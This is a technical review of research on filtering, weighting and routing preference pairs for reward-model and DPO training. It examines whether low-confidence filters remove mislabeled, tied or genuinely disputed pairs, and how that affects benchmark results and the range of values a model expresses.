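Training on the hardest tenth of the pairs worked better than training on a random tenth in all eight comparisons, which would be surprising if most of the hardest pairs were mislabeled. But the full dataset produced the best reward model in three of four cases. On the Skywork data, the reward model trained on all the pairs was 83.5% accurate on reasoning, compared with 61.4% for the one trained on the hardest tenth.

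On the Skywork data, the language model trained on the hardest tenth of the pairs beat the one trained on all of them by 2.4 points, but a model trained on a random tenth also beat the one trained on all of them, by 1.5 points. More than half of the apparent benefit of filtering therefore came from training on less data, regardless of which pairs were kept. Afzali and colleagues' comparison includes no random 30% subset, so it cannot rule out a similar effect.

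Qi and colleagues also tried Selective DPO with a tenth of the data. After adjusting for length, the resulting models were no better than models trained on a random tenth. This is not a fair test of the method, because Gao and colleagues keep half of UltraFeedback when they use it, and they report that keeping too little leaves only the simplest examples.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, favor hard pairs for a different reason. They have a language model rewrite UltraFeedback responses to be better or worse in one respect, such as factual accuracy, so the instruction determines which response is labeled better. They also match pairs of responses with unrelated questions and label them as ties, which trains the reward model to ignore style. They then score the new pairs with a baseline reward model trained on the original data, and keep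 those it gets wrong or scores with low confidence, along with all the original pairs.

With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, this method scored 85.5% on RewardBench, compared with 79.1% for ordinary training and 83.5% for an earlier method of adding artificial pairs. These results show that a reward model can learn well from data that includes many pairs its predecessor got wrong, provided there is a separate reason to trust the labels. The scores are for the whole method, so they don't show how much the filter contributed.

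### Four causes of a low probability

These findings can all be true because a model may give the labeled winner a low probability for at least four reasons.

| Cause | What training on the pair does | Better treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The label is wrong | Teaches the model the opposite of what people want | Correct or discard it |
| The responses are equally good | Separates responses that should have similar scores | Discard it or label it a tie |
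| People disagree | Teaches one side's preference as if everyone shared it | Collect more votes and keep the vote share |
| The model has not learned the difference | Corrects the model | Keep it and add similar pairs |

The best rule depends on how common each cause is. At the rates Skywork found in its human checks, a developer who discarded labels that the reward model contradicted would lose 43 correct labels per 100 discarded with one older model, but only 8 with the best combination.

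The language model being trained matters too. Gao and colleagues started from models fine-tuned on a single collection of conversations, whereas Qi and colleagues started from Tulu 3, which had already been broadly fine-tuned. Tulu 3 may have been able to learn from comparisons that were too hard for Gao and colleagues' models, though neither study tested this.

How difficult a pair is for a language model also differs from how confident a separate reward model is about it. When Gao and colleagues sorted pairs into easy, medium and difficult groups, the margins from ArmoRM, an independent reward model, overlapped heavily between groups. Filtering by ArmoRM's margins would have selected quite different pairs, so the success of Selective DPO is only weak evidence for filters that use a separate reward model.

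### The cost in data

A stricter filter can remove nearly all of a dataset without lowering a benchmark score. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* using Direct Nash Optimization, which repeats DPO on newly generated responses. In each of three rounds, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model writes several responses to each prompt. GPT-4o rates these and its own response from 0 to 6, and the model trains on pairs whose ratings differ by at least a chosen amount.

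| Minimum rating gap | Pairs selected | Average rating of rejected response | Length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 3.70 | 36.6% |
| 2 | 55,402 | 3.39 | 37.7% |
| 3 | 24,926 | 2.01 | 39.0% |
| 4 | 13,575 | 1.42 | 37.4% |
| 5 | 1,815 | 0.92 | 38.1% |

Raising the minimum gap from 1 to 5 removed 99% of the pairs, yet the win rates differed by at most 2.4 points. Each setting had only one run, and the standard error of an unadjusted win rate was up to 1.9 points, so the results don't establish that any gap is best. Because every run used a filter, the experiment also can't show whether requiring even a one-point gap helped, although Tsai and colleagues note that the method's original developers found filtering beneficial.

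Pairs with small rating gaps may still be useful as training data, because AlpacaEval has only 805 prompts and may not measure what a model could learn from the other 147,000 pairs. If a subject accounts for one pair in a thousand and the filter treats all subjects alike, about 149 of its pairs remain at a gap of 1 and two at a gap of 5. The remaining pairs also mostly contrast an excellent response with a nearly useless one, so the model gets little practice at choosing between two good answers.

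### Judges that share the filter's tastes

A filter can look better than it is if the model that evaluates the result has the same biases as the model that chose the data. Suppose the longer response is the labeled winner in 55% of pairs. A reward model biased toward length assigns high confidence to 60% of these labels but to only 30% of the labels that favor the shorter response. After low-confidence pairs are discarded, the longer response is the labeled winner in 71% of the remaining pairs. A language model trained on the filtered pairs will probably write longer answers, and a judge model with the same bias will score those answers higher.

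The experiments by Afzali and colleagues are vulnerable to this problem. Their small reward models agreed with the human labels on only about 64% of pairs, yet a larger Skywork reward model scored responses from models trained on their labels higher than responses from models trained on human labels. The small models may have corrected many human errors, or they may share the Skywork model's preferences. The experiments can't distinguish these explanations without human ratings of the final responses.

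The problem is more obvious in the Direct Nash Optimization study, where GPT-4o wrote some of the training responses, rated all of them, judged the final win rates and was one of the opponents. In the main runs, GPT-4o's response was the preferred one in 23% to 67% of the new pairs selected in each round. When Llama 3.1 70B did the rating instead, the length-adjusted win rate rose by 8.4 points over the original model's, compared with 13.6 with GPT-4o. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether GPT-4o gave better ratings or favored a model that had learned to resemble it.

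A chat judge can miss a drop in math performance. In Selective DPO, all four language models did worse on the GSM8K math problems when trained on the easiest half of the data than with ordinary DPO.

| Language model | Ordinary DPO | Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 30.4% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 54.8% | 48.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 44.4% | 43.7% |

Mistral's accuracy fell by half, although its win rate on AlpacaEval more than doubled. Gao and colleagues say accuracy fell because the filter removed many mathematical pairs and because the model often wrote correct answers in a conversational style that the answer-checking program didn't accept. When they kept 60% of the data instead of 50%, Mistral's accuracy recovered to 28.6%.

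### Weighting pairs by confidence

Weighting pairs by confidence avoids having to choose a threshold. Afzali and colleagues multiply each pair's DPO loss by 2p − 1, where p is the reward model's confidence in the response it prefers. The weight is 0.1 for a confidence of 0.55, 0.5 for 0.75 and 0.9 for 0.95. They compared this with keeping only the 30% or 40% of pairs with the highest confidence, using two combinations of models and three versions of the dataset. In all six comparisons, weighting scored 0.6 to 10.6 points higher than the better of the two filters.

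With the Qwen models, weighting pairs by p gave an average score of 69.4%, compared with 72.7% for 2p − 1. A likely reason is that p never falls below 0.5 when the reward model assigns the labels, so even an exact tie gets half the maximum weight.

At the start of DPO, weighting a pair by 2p − 1 has the same effect as training on both orders of the pair with weights p and 1 − p. Later, training on both orders stops widening the margin between the responses once the language model's own probability reaches p, while the 2p − 1 weight keeps widening it, though more slowly for uncertain pairs. Training on both orders is therefore better for a developer who wants the model to preserve a 60/40 split.

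The comparison used single runs and the same Skywork judge, so it doesn't settle whether weighting is better in general. Poor calibration also distorts the weights. If a reward model's margins are twice as large as they should be, a pair that should get a weight of 0.46 gets 0.76 instead. Like filtering, weighting gives little influence to pairs with low confidence scores, including those that score low because the reward model hasn't learned to tell the two responses apart.

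### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

A developer can send an uncertain pair to a stronger judge instead of discarding it. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, do this during reinforcement learning. They use a fast reward model for most comparisons and send only the uncertain ones to a language model that reasons before giving a verdict, because using the stronger judge for every comparison would make training too slow. On the hard level of RM-Bench, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 judged 78.9% of pairs correctly, compared with 46.6% for a Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters.

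Their router is meant to distinguish a lack of data from disagreement among people. The reward model takes both responses together as input and calculates a raw score gap g and a number u, which is near 1 for pairs like its training data and grows as pairs become less familiar. The final margin is g / u. Suppose one pair has g = 0.4 and u = 1, and another has g = 1.2 and u = 3. Both have a margin of 0.4 and a confidence of 0.60, so a confidence filter would treat them the same. The router uses only u, so it sends just the unfamiliar pair to the judge. Xu and colleagues reason that a stronger judge can add knowledge the reward model lacks, but can do little about a question on which people's preferences differ.

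On RewardBench and RM-Bench, the reward model was less accurate on pairs with a higher u. Using u to choose which pairs to send to the judge also gave higher accuracy than sending the same number of random pairs, and it produced better language models. This shows that u is informative, but not that it cleanly separates the two kinds of uncertainty. If a disputed pair reaches the judge, the judge labels it a win for one response or a tie. Training treats a win as a high-confidence result, so the pair stays in the data but the dispute is no longer recorded.

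*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes a similar arrangement for AI judges that oversee stronger AI systems. A judge should flag cases where it needs help, which requires its confidence to be calibrated against the most reliable oversight available. The paper warns that general-purpose language models report their uncertainty with uneven accuracy, so a developer can't assume that the judge will pass a pair on to a person when it should.

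Routing is affordable for fixed datasets, where speed matters less. At Skywork's example prices of one cent per pair for models and 50 cents for a person, rechecking the least certain 20,000 pairs in a dataset of 100,000 would cost $200 with models or $10,000 with people. A developer could also have models recheck all 20,000 and people label a random 1,000 of them for another $500. For pairs with a clear right answer, that sample would give the share of wrong labels to within about three percentage points, which is usually enough to decide whether to keep, discard or flip the rest.

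## Are low-confidence pairs the disputed ones?

A confidence filter uses only a reward model's scores, so it targets disputed pairs only if the model gives them low confidence. In theory, a well-calibrated model should give them low confidence. But in the most direct test so far, small margins between the two responses' scores did not distinguish disputed pairs from others. Filters based on annotators' agreement remove disputed pairs by design.

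### What a cutoff should remove

Suppose a developer discards every pair with a confidence below 0.7. If annotators split 60/40 on a pair, a model calibrated to single votes gives it a confidence of 0.60. A model calibrated to majority votes of three or five people gives it 0.65 or 0.68, respectively. The developer discards the pair in all three cases. But if the single-vote model's margins were three times too large, it would give the pair 0.77, and the developer would keep it.

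| What the confidence matches | Pairs below a cutoff of 0.7 |
|---|---|
| Single votes | Splits closer than 70/30 |
| Majority of three | Splits closer than 64/36 |
| Majority of five | Splits closer than 61/39 |
| Single votes, but with margins three times too large | Splits closer than 57/43 |
| Majority of the whole population | Exact ties only |

Better calibration can therefore make a filter remove more disputed pairs. If the developer divides the overconfident model's margins by 3 to correct it but leaves the cutoff at 0.7, the filter starts to discard pairs with splits between 57/43 and 70/30, which it used to keep.

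A developer can keep these pairs and still lose the evidence of disagreement. If the developer also discards labels that contradict the overconfident model, only the majority's votes remain, and the next model learns from data in which all the annotators appear to agree.

Collecting more votes doesn't avoid the problem if the developer still filters by margin. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that a Bradley-Terry model trained on vote shares can represent disagreement only by shrinking the margin. As the model gets better at predicting how people voted, more of the disputed pairs fall below the cutoff.

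This argument depends on the model being less confident about the pairs people dispute, and calibration alone doesn't guarantee that. If half of a dataset's pairs split 60/40 and half split 90/10, a model that gives every pair a confidence of 0.75 is perfectly calibrated to single votes, but removing pairs with confidence below 0.7 leaves all the disputed pairs in the dataset.

### How common disputes are and what causes them

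In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind *Chasing the Tail*, tested whether reward models' scores distinguish disputed pairs from other pairs. They used two datasets. In MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs), four annotators per pair chose the better response or a tie, and said whether their preference was slight or significant. In HelpSteer2 (about 12,000 pairs), three to five annotators rated each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5. The researchers treated a one-point difference between the two responses' ratings as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

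A pair counted as disputed if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless all the votes were ties or slight preferences. This was true of 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Annotators had significant preferences for opposite responses in 11% and 15% of pairs, respectively.

One dissenting vote can be enough to make a pair disputed, so mistakes could produce many of these cases. If four annotators all had the same preference but each clicked the wrong response 10% of the time, they would disagree on 1 − 0.9⁴ − 0.1⁴ = 34% of pairs. To find out why annotators disagreed, the researchers read 100 disputed pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes. Three of the researchers then classified 50 more pairs from each dataset.

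| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies and one refuses | 5% | 4% |
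| Refusals | Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes or invented facts in a response | 14% | 24% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a dispute can have several causes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disputes come from individual preferences, not annotators' mistakes. The table makes this plausible, since people differ over how long an answer should be. But the researchers inferred the causes by reading the pairs, and they agreed only moderately on how to classify them (Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was just under 0.6). They also couldn't separate settled preferences from non-attitudes, because that requires asking the same person twice.

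### Small margins did not single out disputes

The researchers trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on each dataset, some on majority labels and some on every annotator's vote. They then tested whether small margins identified the disputed pairs among 500 held-out pairs from each dataset.

They measured how well a small margin identifies disputed pairs using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen disputed pair has a smaller margin than a randomly chosen comparison pair. A perfect detector scores 1 and a random one 0.5. For example, if two disputed pairs have margins of 0.3 and 1.0 and two comparison pairs have margins of 0.6 and 2.0, the disputed pair has the smaller margin in three of the four possible matchups, so the AUROC is 0.75.

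The table shows the results for the Bradley-Terry models, including an existing Skywork model with 27 billion parameters. It also gives their average confidence on two kinds of undisputed pair: agreed preferences, where nobody rejected the majority's choice, and agreed ties, where most annotators called the responses equal.

| Test data | Reward model | Confidence, agreed preferences | Confidence, agreed ties | AUROC for disputes |
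|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Trained on majority labels | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| MultiPref | Trained on every vote | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| MultiPref | Skywork 27B | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| HelpSteer2 | Trained on majority labels | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| HelpSteer2 | Trained on every vote | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.49 |

Two models that predicted helpfulness ratings directly also had AUROCs of 0.48 and 0.49 on HelpSteer2. Nemotron, an existing 70-billion-parameter reward model, scored 0.40 on MultiPref. With 500 test pairs, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is about 0.03 to 0.04, so most of these scores are consistent with chance. Nemotron's score is low enough to suggest that its margins were larger on disputed pairs than on the comparison pairs.

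Training on every vote lowered the models' confidence but didn't help them identify disputed pairs. On MultiPref, average confidence on agreed preferences fell from 0.79 to 0.67, and the AUROC stayed below 0.5. A cutoff of 0.7 would therefore discard many pairs on which nobody had rejected the majority's choice. Like the model that gives 0.75 to everything, a model can learn how often people disagree overall without learning which pairs they disagree on. Temperature scaling can't help either, because it doesn't change the order of the margins.

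### Agreed ties may lower the scores

The AUROC also depends on which pairs the disputed ones are compared with. Zhang and colleagues describe the comparison group as pairs with high agreement, but they don't say whether it includes agreed ties. Agreed ties have small margins too, so including them would make a small margin look like a less reliable sign of dispute.

The average gaps suggest that it matters whether the comparison includes agreed ties. One of the rating models had two scores that differed by an average of 1.57 on agreed preferences, 1.22 on disputed pairs and 0.86 on agreed ties. If disputed pairs were compared only with agreed preferences, small gaps would probably identify them somewhat better than chance, but the model's reported AUROC was 0.49, where 0.5 is chance.

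Including ties could explain this, because the AUROC for a mixed comparison group is the weighted average of the AUROCs for its parts. Suppose small margins have an AUROC of 0.56 against agreed preferences and 0.35 against agreed ties. If a third of the comparison group are ties, the overall AUROC is (2/3) × 0.56 + (1/3) × 0.35 = 0.49.

The study therefore shows that small margins don't separate disputed pairs from all other pairs, though confidence filters might still discard disputed pairs slightly more often than agreed preferences. Low confidence is more clearly linked to agreed ties, on which all the models in the table were 8 to 13 points less confident than on agreed preferences. The margin can therefore help developers somewhat in removing near ties, but they need another measure to find disputes.

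### Reward models that predict a spread

Distributional reward models, like the one that Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed, predict a range of scores for each response, which can show whether annotators are indifferent or divided. In the version that Zhang and colleagues developed, the model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response. The difference between two responses' scores then follows a normal distribution with mean μ_A − μ_B and variance

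s_A² + s_B² − 2ρ s_A s_B.

The correlation ρ accounts for annotators judging similar responses similarly. During training, the researchers set ρ according to the share of annotators who called the pair a tie.

A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a vote for a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 in either direction as a vote for a slight preference, and anything larger as a vote for a significant preference. Training brings the predicted share of each vote close to the actual share. The table shows the predictions for two invented pairs with equal means.

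| Standard deviation of the difference | Significantly A | Slightly A | Tie | Slightly B | Significantly B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 16% | 68% | 16% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 23% | 17% | 20% | 17% | 23% |

A Bradley-Terry model would give both pairs a confidence of 0.5, while the distributional model's output shows that the first is a near tie and the second is disputed.

To find disputes, the researchers computed |μ_A − μ_B| − λ(s_A + s_B) for each pair, with lower values indicating more disagreement. They chose the weight λ using 500 other pairs. This score had an AUROC of 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. A second kind of model, which predicts how many annotators will give each rating from 1 to 5, reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. Both kinds of model were about as accurate as ordinary reward models at choosing the preferred response.

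These are real improvements, but a filter with an AUROC of 0.65 is still weak. If the dispute scores of disputed and undisputed pairs are each normally distributed with the same spread, a cutoff that catches half the disputed pairs also flags 29% of the undisputed ones. When 24% of all pairs are disputed, only 35% of the flagged pairs are actually disputed. Such a filter is useful for deciding where to collect more votes but too inaccurate for labeling individual pairs.

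The researchers also used the rating model to find prompts in WildBench, a chat benchmark that a language model judges, on which people would probably disagree. In 21 of the 50 prompts with the highest predicted disagreement, one response complied and another refused, and the benchmark's judge preferred the complying response every time.

### Measuring the spread

Preference pairs alone don't determine the size of the spread, because multiplying every mean and standard deviation by 10 doesn't change the probability that one response beats another. Fang and colleagues prove that two extra labels per response solve this problem. One label records whether the response's quality exceeds a low threshold, and the other records whether it exceeds a high one. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. A response with an 84% chance of passing the first and a 16% chance of passing the second has a mean of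 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the chances are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2.

Their method outperformed the alternatives on four datasets with divided votes, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. But the extra labels came from other reward models or language-model judges, so the measured spread depends partly on those models' outputs. The fixed boundaries of 0.5 and 1.5 in Zhang and colleagues' method also set a scale, using people's own reports of how strong their preferences are.

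A normal distribution also misrepresents split opinions. If half of people rate a response 1 and half rate it 5, a normal distribution with the right mean and spread peaks at 3, a rating nobody gave. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) avoid this by training a model to turn random noise into plausible scores, so that repeated samples can form several peaks. They report that the peaks become more distinct as human disagreement grows. However, one of their two models learned from pairs with a single label each, using artificial scores a fixed distance apart, so its training data didn't distinguish a near tie from an obvious choice.

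*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses a small ensemble of reward functions to represent disagreement between people rather than a lack of data. If three of five functions strongly favor response A and two strongly favor B, the ensemble represents a 60/40 split without treating anyone's preference as weak. The method doesn't sort annotators into groups beforehand.

### Models agree less with divided annotators

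Other evidence suggests that confidence should be lower on disputed items. Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, had three language models label comments and emails for toxicity, offensiveness or politeness. Across about 75,000 labels, the best predictor of whether a model agreed with an annotator was how divided the annotators were on that text, with less agreement when votes were more divided. Annotators' gender, race and education mattered much less.

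The researchers note that this is partly automatic, since no single label can match more than 60% of annotators on an item that splits them 60/40. But that limit also applies to reward models. If a model is about as confident on a disputed pair as on an agreed one, it must be more overconfident about individual votes on the disputed pair.

### Language-model judges usually pick a winner

Many developers use language models to label pairs, and these judges often pick a clear winner even when human annotators disagree. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on MultiPref, a judge picked a winner in 74% of pairs where annotators disagreed and 73% of those where they agreed on a preference. On HelpSteer2, the judge was somewhat more cautious about disputed pairs, picking a winner in 57% of them, compared with 65% of pairs with an agreed preference.

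Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, tested five models on questions without a consensus, such as moral dilemmas and matters of taste. Where human votes were recorded, they generally kept only questions on which no answer had more than 70% support. Each model wrote a short case for each side, then judged the two cases with the option of calling a tie. When the models compared the cases directly, they called a tie less than 15% of the time in 44 of the 50 combinations of model and dataset, and at most 39% of the time in the other six.

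When the models instead scored each case separately from 0 to 10, they gave both sides the same score 18% to 86% of the time, because they tended to give high scores to any well-argued case. A filter that requires a gap of at least one point, like the loosest one that Tsai and colleagues tested, would discard all of these ties. But a developer who asked the same judge to compare the answers directly would keep most of the disputed pairs, with one side labeled as the winner.

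A judge that names a winner isn't necessarily confident, because even if it sees only a 0.55 probability that one response is better, it has to pick a side unless it calls a tie. The study also used models from 2023 and 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and newer models may call more ties.

### Calibrating to votes instead of majority labels

Temperature scaling fitted to majority labels may still leave a model overconfident about how people vote. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) measured this effect in image classifiers and in language models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The image dataset had about 51 human labels per item, and the language dataset had 100. For each model, Dogah fitted one temperature to single labels and another to the full distribution of votes.

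In all nine combinations of model and dataset, the temperature fitted to votes was higher than the one fitted to single labels, about 1.3 times as high for images and 2.2 to 3.5 times for language. Calibrating to single labels also worsened the Brier score, measured against the votes, by an average of 0.003 for images and 0.079 for language.

A difference this large could change which pairs a filter removes. If a pair has a confidence of 0.90 after temperature scaling to majority labels, tripling the temperature lowers that confidence to 0.68, below a cutoff of 0.7. Agreed pairs lose confidence too, so the filter would discard more of both kinds. It would remove disputed pairs at a higher rate only if they already had smaller margins than agreed pairs.

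The language results probably overstate the effect of the labels. In five of the six language combinations, the temperature fitted to votes also gave a lower ECE on majority labels. This suggests that the other temperature came from easier examples and fit this unusually ambiguous dataset poorly, whichever labels were used. The models were also small classifiers, not reward models, and on half of the language combinations they chose the correct one of three answers only 50% to 53% of the time.

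### Filters that use agreement directly

An agreement filter can identify disputes without a reward model because it uses the votes themselves. The first public release of HelpSteer2 was filtered this way. It had about 10,000 samples and left out those with high disagreement, according to Zhang and colleagues, three of whom helped create the dataset. The Skywork and Nemotron models in their study were both trained on HelpSteer2 data, which may help explain why neither could identify disputes.

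In *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) applied an agreement filter to a benchmark for reward models that handle text, images, video and audio. Three doctoral students judged each pair against a written criterion, and the team removed the 15% of samples on which the students couldn't reach a consensus. The benchmark therefore can't measure how a reward model handles such disputes, though the filter did not remove disputed pairs from the team's training data.

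Anthropic's 2022 rule kept only comparisons in which a worker expressed more than the weakest available preference. According to the passage that Chalkidis quotes, the rule used the strength of one worker's preference, not agreement between workers. It therefore removed pairs that an annotator found nearly even, but kept those on which two people would strongly disagree. Anthropic also didn't screen workers by how often they agreed. OpenAI did screen its annotators for InstructGPT, partly by how closely their rankings matched the researchers' own, which can reduce disagreement before there is any data to filter.

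Agreement filters also make errors when few people vote. Suppose a developer collects three votes per pair and keeps only unanimous pairs. The filter keeps a pair that splits people 60/40 with probability 0.6³ + 0.4³ = 0.28, and a 90/10 pair with probability 0.9³ + 0.1³ = 0.73, so it removes 27% of the 90/10 pairs. In 23% of the 60/40 pairs it keeps, all three votes favor the response that most people would reject.

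Developers who use a confidence filter can check whether it is also removing disputed pairs. They can collect five votes on each of 200 pairs the filter discarded and 200 it kept, for about $1,000 at 50 cents a vote. If roughly 30% of pairs are disputed, they can estimate the difference in dispute rates between the two groups to within about nine percentage points. To tell disputes from near ties, they should let annotators choose a tie and say how strong their preference is.

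## Does removing disputed pairs narrow a model's values?

Removing disputed pairs could narrow a model's values, but the closest experiment measured toxicity, not the range of views a model expresses. Other studies show many views are missing before any filtering. Training can also suppress a minority's preference even when the developer keeps every vote.

### Three measures of narrowing

A model's values have narrowed if its answers express fewer viewpoints, if it predicts minority preferences less accurately, or if it favors one side more strongly on contested questions. A developer can test the first by sampling several answers to the same prompt and counting the viewpoints. Testing the second requires held-out votes from people whose group or identity the developer knows. To test the third, the developer compares how often the model takes each side with how often people do.

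A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a reward model may accurately predict that 40% of people prefer a gentle answer, while the language model trained on its scores gives the blunt answer almost every time.

Average accuracy can hide a large loss for a small group. If accuracy falls from 65% to 55% for a group that casts 10% of the votes, overall accuracy falls by only one point. In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) split the results of a DPO-trained model by annotators' education. The groups with the fewest comparisons tended to have below-average margins in favor of their preferred responses.

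As with the benchmark results, a fair test also needs a random filter of the same size for comparison.

### The closest experiment

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity, using a five-point scale. About three people rated each of the 1,761 prompt-response pairs, and they disagreed on roughly 85% of the pairs.

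The researchers then handled the disagreement in five ways and used each version of the toxicity ratings to train seven language models with DPO. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the trained models' answers from 0 to 1. The label counts in the table follow from the researchers' descriptions of each method.

| Treatment of disagreement | Labels | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
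| Average the ratings | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Take the majority rating | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Take one rater's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | about 260 | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority vote did, and about six times as much as keeping only unanimous ratings did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters is useful information and that filtering for consensus suppresses minority perspectives.

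However, the full set had three times as many labels as the majority version and about 20 times as many as the unanimous version. A random sample of 260 ratings might have done just as badly as the unanimous ones, but the researchers didn't test this.

Averaging and majority vote both leave one label per pair, so the number of labels can't explain why averaging reduced toxicity 45% more. Averaging also erases disagreement, since ratings of 1 and 5 average to 3, the same as two ratings of 3. Averaging probably did better because every rater affects the result. Under majority vote, three raters who give three different ratings produce a tie, which the researchers broke at random. This may be why majority vote did little better than picking one rater.

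Lower toxicity also doesn't mean a wider range of values, since a model that answered every question about gender with the same polite sentence would have very low toxicity. The experiment shows that discarding ratings can waste useful information, but it doesn't show whether the models' views narrowed.

In the same study, the researchers trained models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives', and models trained on White and Black participants' ratings differed by a similar amount. A filter that removes one group's ratings more often could therefore change a model's behavior.

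The change in toxicity would probably be small unless the filter removed far more of one group's ratings than another's. If toxicity varies in proportion to the mix of raters, raising the share of women from 50% to 60% would change it by only about 0.0035. Raters within each group also disagreed a lot, so a filter could remove many people's views without changing the balance between groups.

### Views that are missing from the start

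A preference dataset can't record a preference for an answer that nobody was offered. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) compared the preferences of 15,000 people with the answers of 21 language models. YouGov recruited nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice or writing help. They used two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other runs from "survival" values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression. For each prompt, people chose among four responses: one from each end of a dimension, a balanced response and a language model's default answer. The 21 models answered the same prompts freely, and a judge based on GPT-4o placed their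 answers on the same dimensions.

People's choices varied widely in every country and centered on the balanced response. When answering in English, all 21 models leaned toward secular and self-expression values. The models' range covered only 41% of people's scores.

Part of the variation among people may be chance. Each person saw 20 prompts, about seven of them on any one dimension if the two had equal numbers of prompts. Someone who picked at random among the three written responses would get a score with a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model's score would vary less because it averaged about 21 prompts. Chance makes the 41% figure uncertain, but it can't explain why all the models leaned the same way.

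The models' lean affects preference data because developers usually sample candidate responses from such models. On average, a set of four sampled answers included a traditional one 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time. In a dataset of 1,000 such prompts, annotators could not choose a traditional answer for about 850. If annotators disagreed on the other 150, an agreement filter would remove many of the only comparisons that can record a preference for traditional answers.

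Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested whether more varied candidate responses would help. For each prompt, they asked a single model to write four responses that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented answer rose to 53%. They then had the judge label pairs according to one value at a time and trained models to favor that value. Models trained on ordinary candidates beat the originals only about half the time, even when the candidates came from 21 different models. Models trained on the deliberately varied candidates won about 70% to 90% of comparisons.

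The same judge labeled the data and scored the results, so the experiment doesn't show that people would prefer the new answers. But it is good evidence that a model can't learn a value from a dataset of similar answers that don't express it, a problem that turning off a filter would not solve.

The team used varied candidate responses to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts in the dataset, so researchers could use it to test directly what an agreement filter removes.

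### Keeping the pairs a reward model gets wrong

A developer can also reverse the usual filter and keep the labels that a general reward model contradicts. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) did this with PRISM participants from seven countries, including Chile, Mexico and Canada. The researchers kept pairs where p, here the general model's probability for the labeled winner, was below 0.5. They reasoned that the model had already learned the preferences it shared with each country.

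They also gave the strongest disagreements less weight, because these may be mistakes or extreme views. In the basic version, a pair's weight is p / (1 − p), capped at 1, so a pair at p = 0.45 gets 0.82 and a pair at p = 0.05 gets 0.05.

The table shows average accuracy across the seven countries with a small OpenAssistant reward model as the starting point. The last column covers only the test pairs that the general model gets wrong, so the general model scores zero there by definition.

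| Training data for each country | All test pairs | Pairs the general model gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None (general model) | 58.6% | 0% |
| All pairs | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Only pairs with p below 0.5 | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| Only pairs with p below 0.5, weighted | 62.7% | 40.6% |
| Tuned filter and weights | 63.4% | 28.7% |

Filtering alone made the reward models worse than guessing. With only the general model's mistakes to learn from, they may have learned to reverse its judgments. A second experiment, with a larger reward model called Tülu 3, supports this explanation. Tülu 3 was right on 62.6% of test pairs, so reversing all its choices would give 37.4% accuracy, which is close to the 39.1% that filtering alone gave.

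The fourth row is the most encouraging result for minority preferences. Combining the filter with weights raised accuracy on the distinctive pairs to 41%, from 27% when training on all the pairs, without reducing overall accuracy. The tuned version had the best overall accuracy but lost most of the gain on distinctive pairs. For that version, the researchers raised the cutoff to 0.7, which also lets in pairs the general model gets right.

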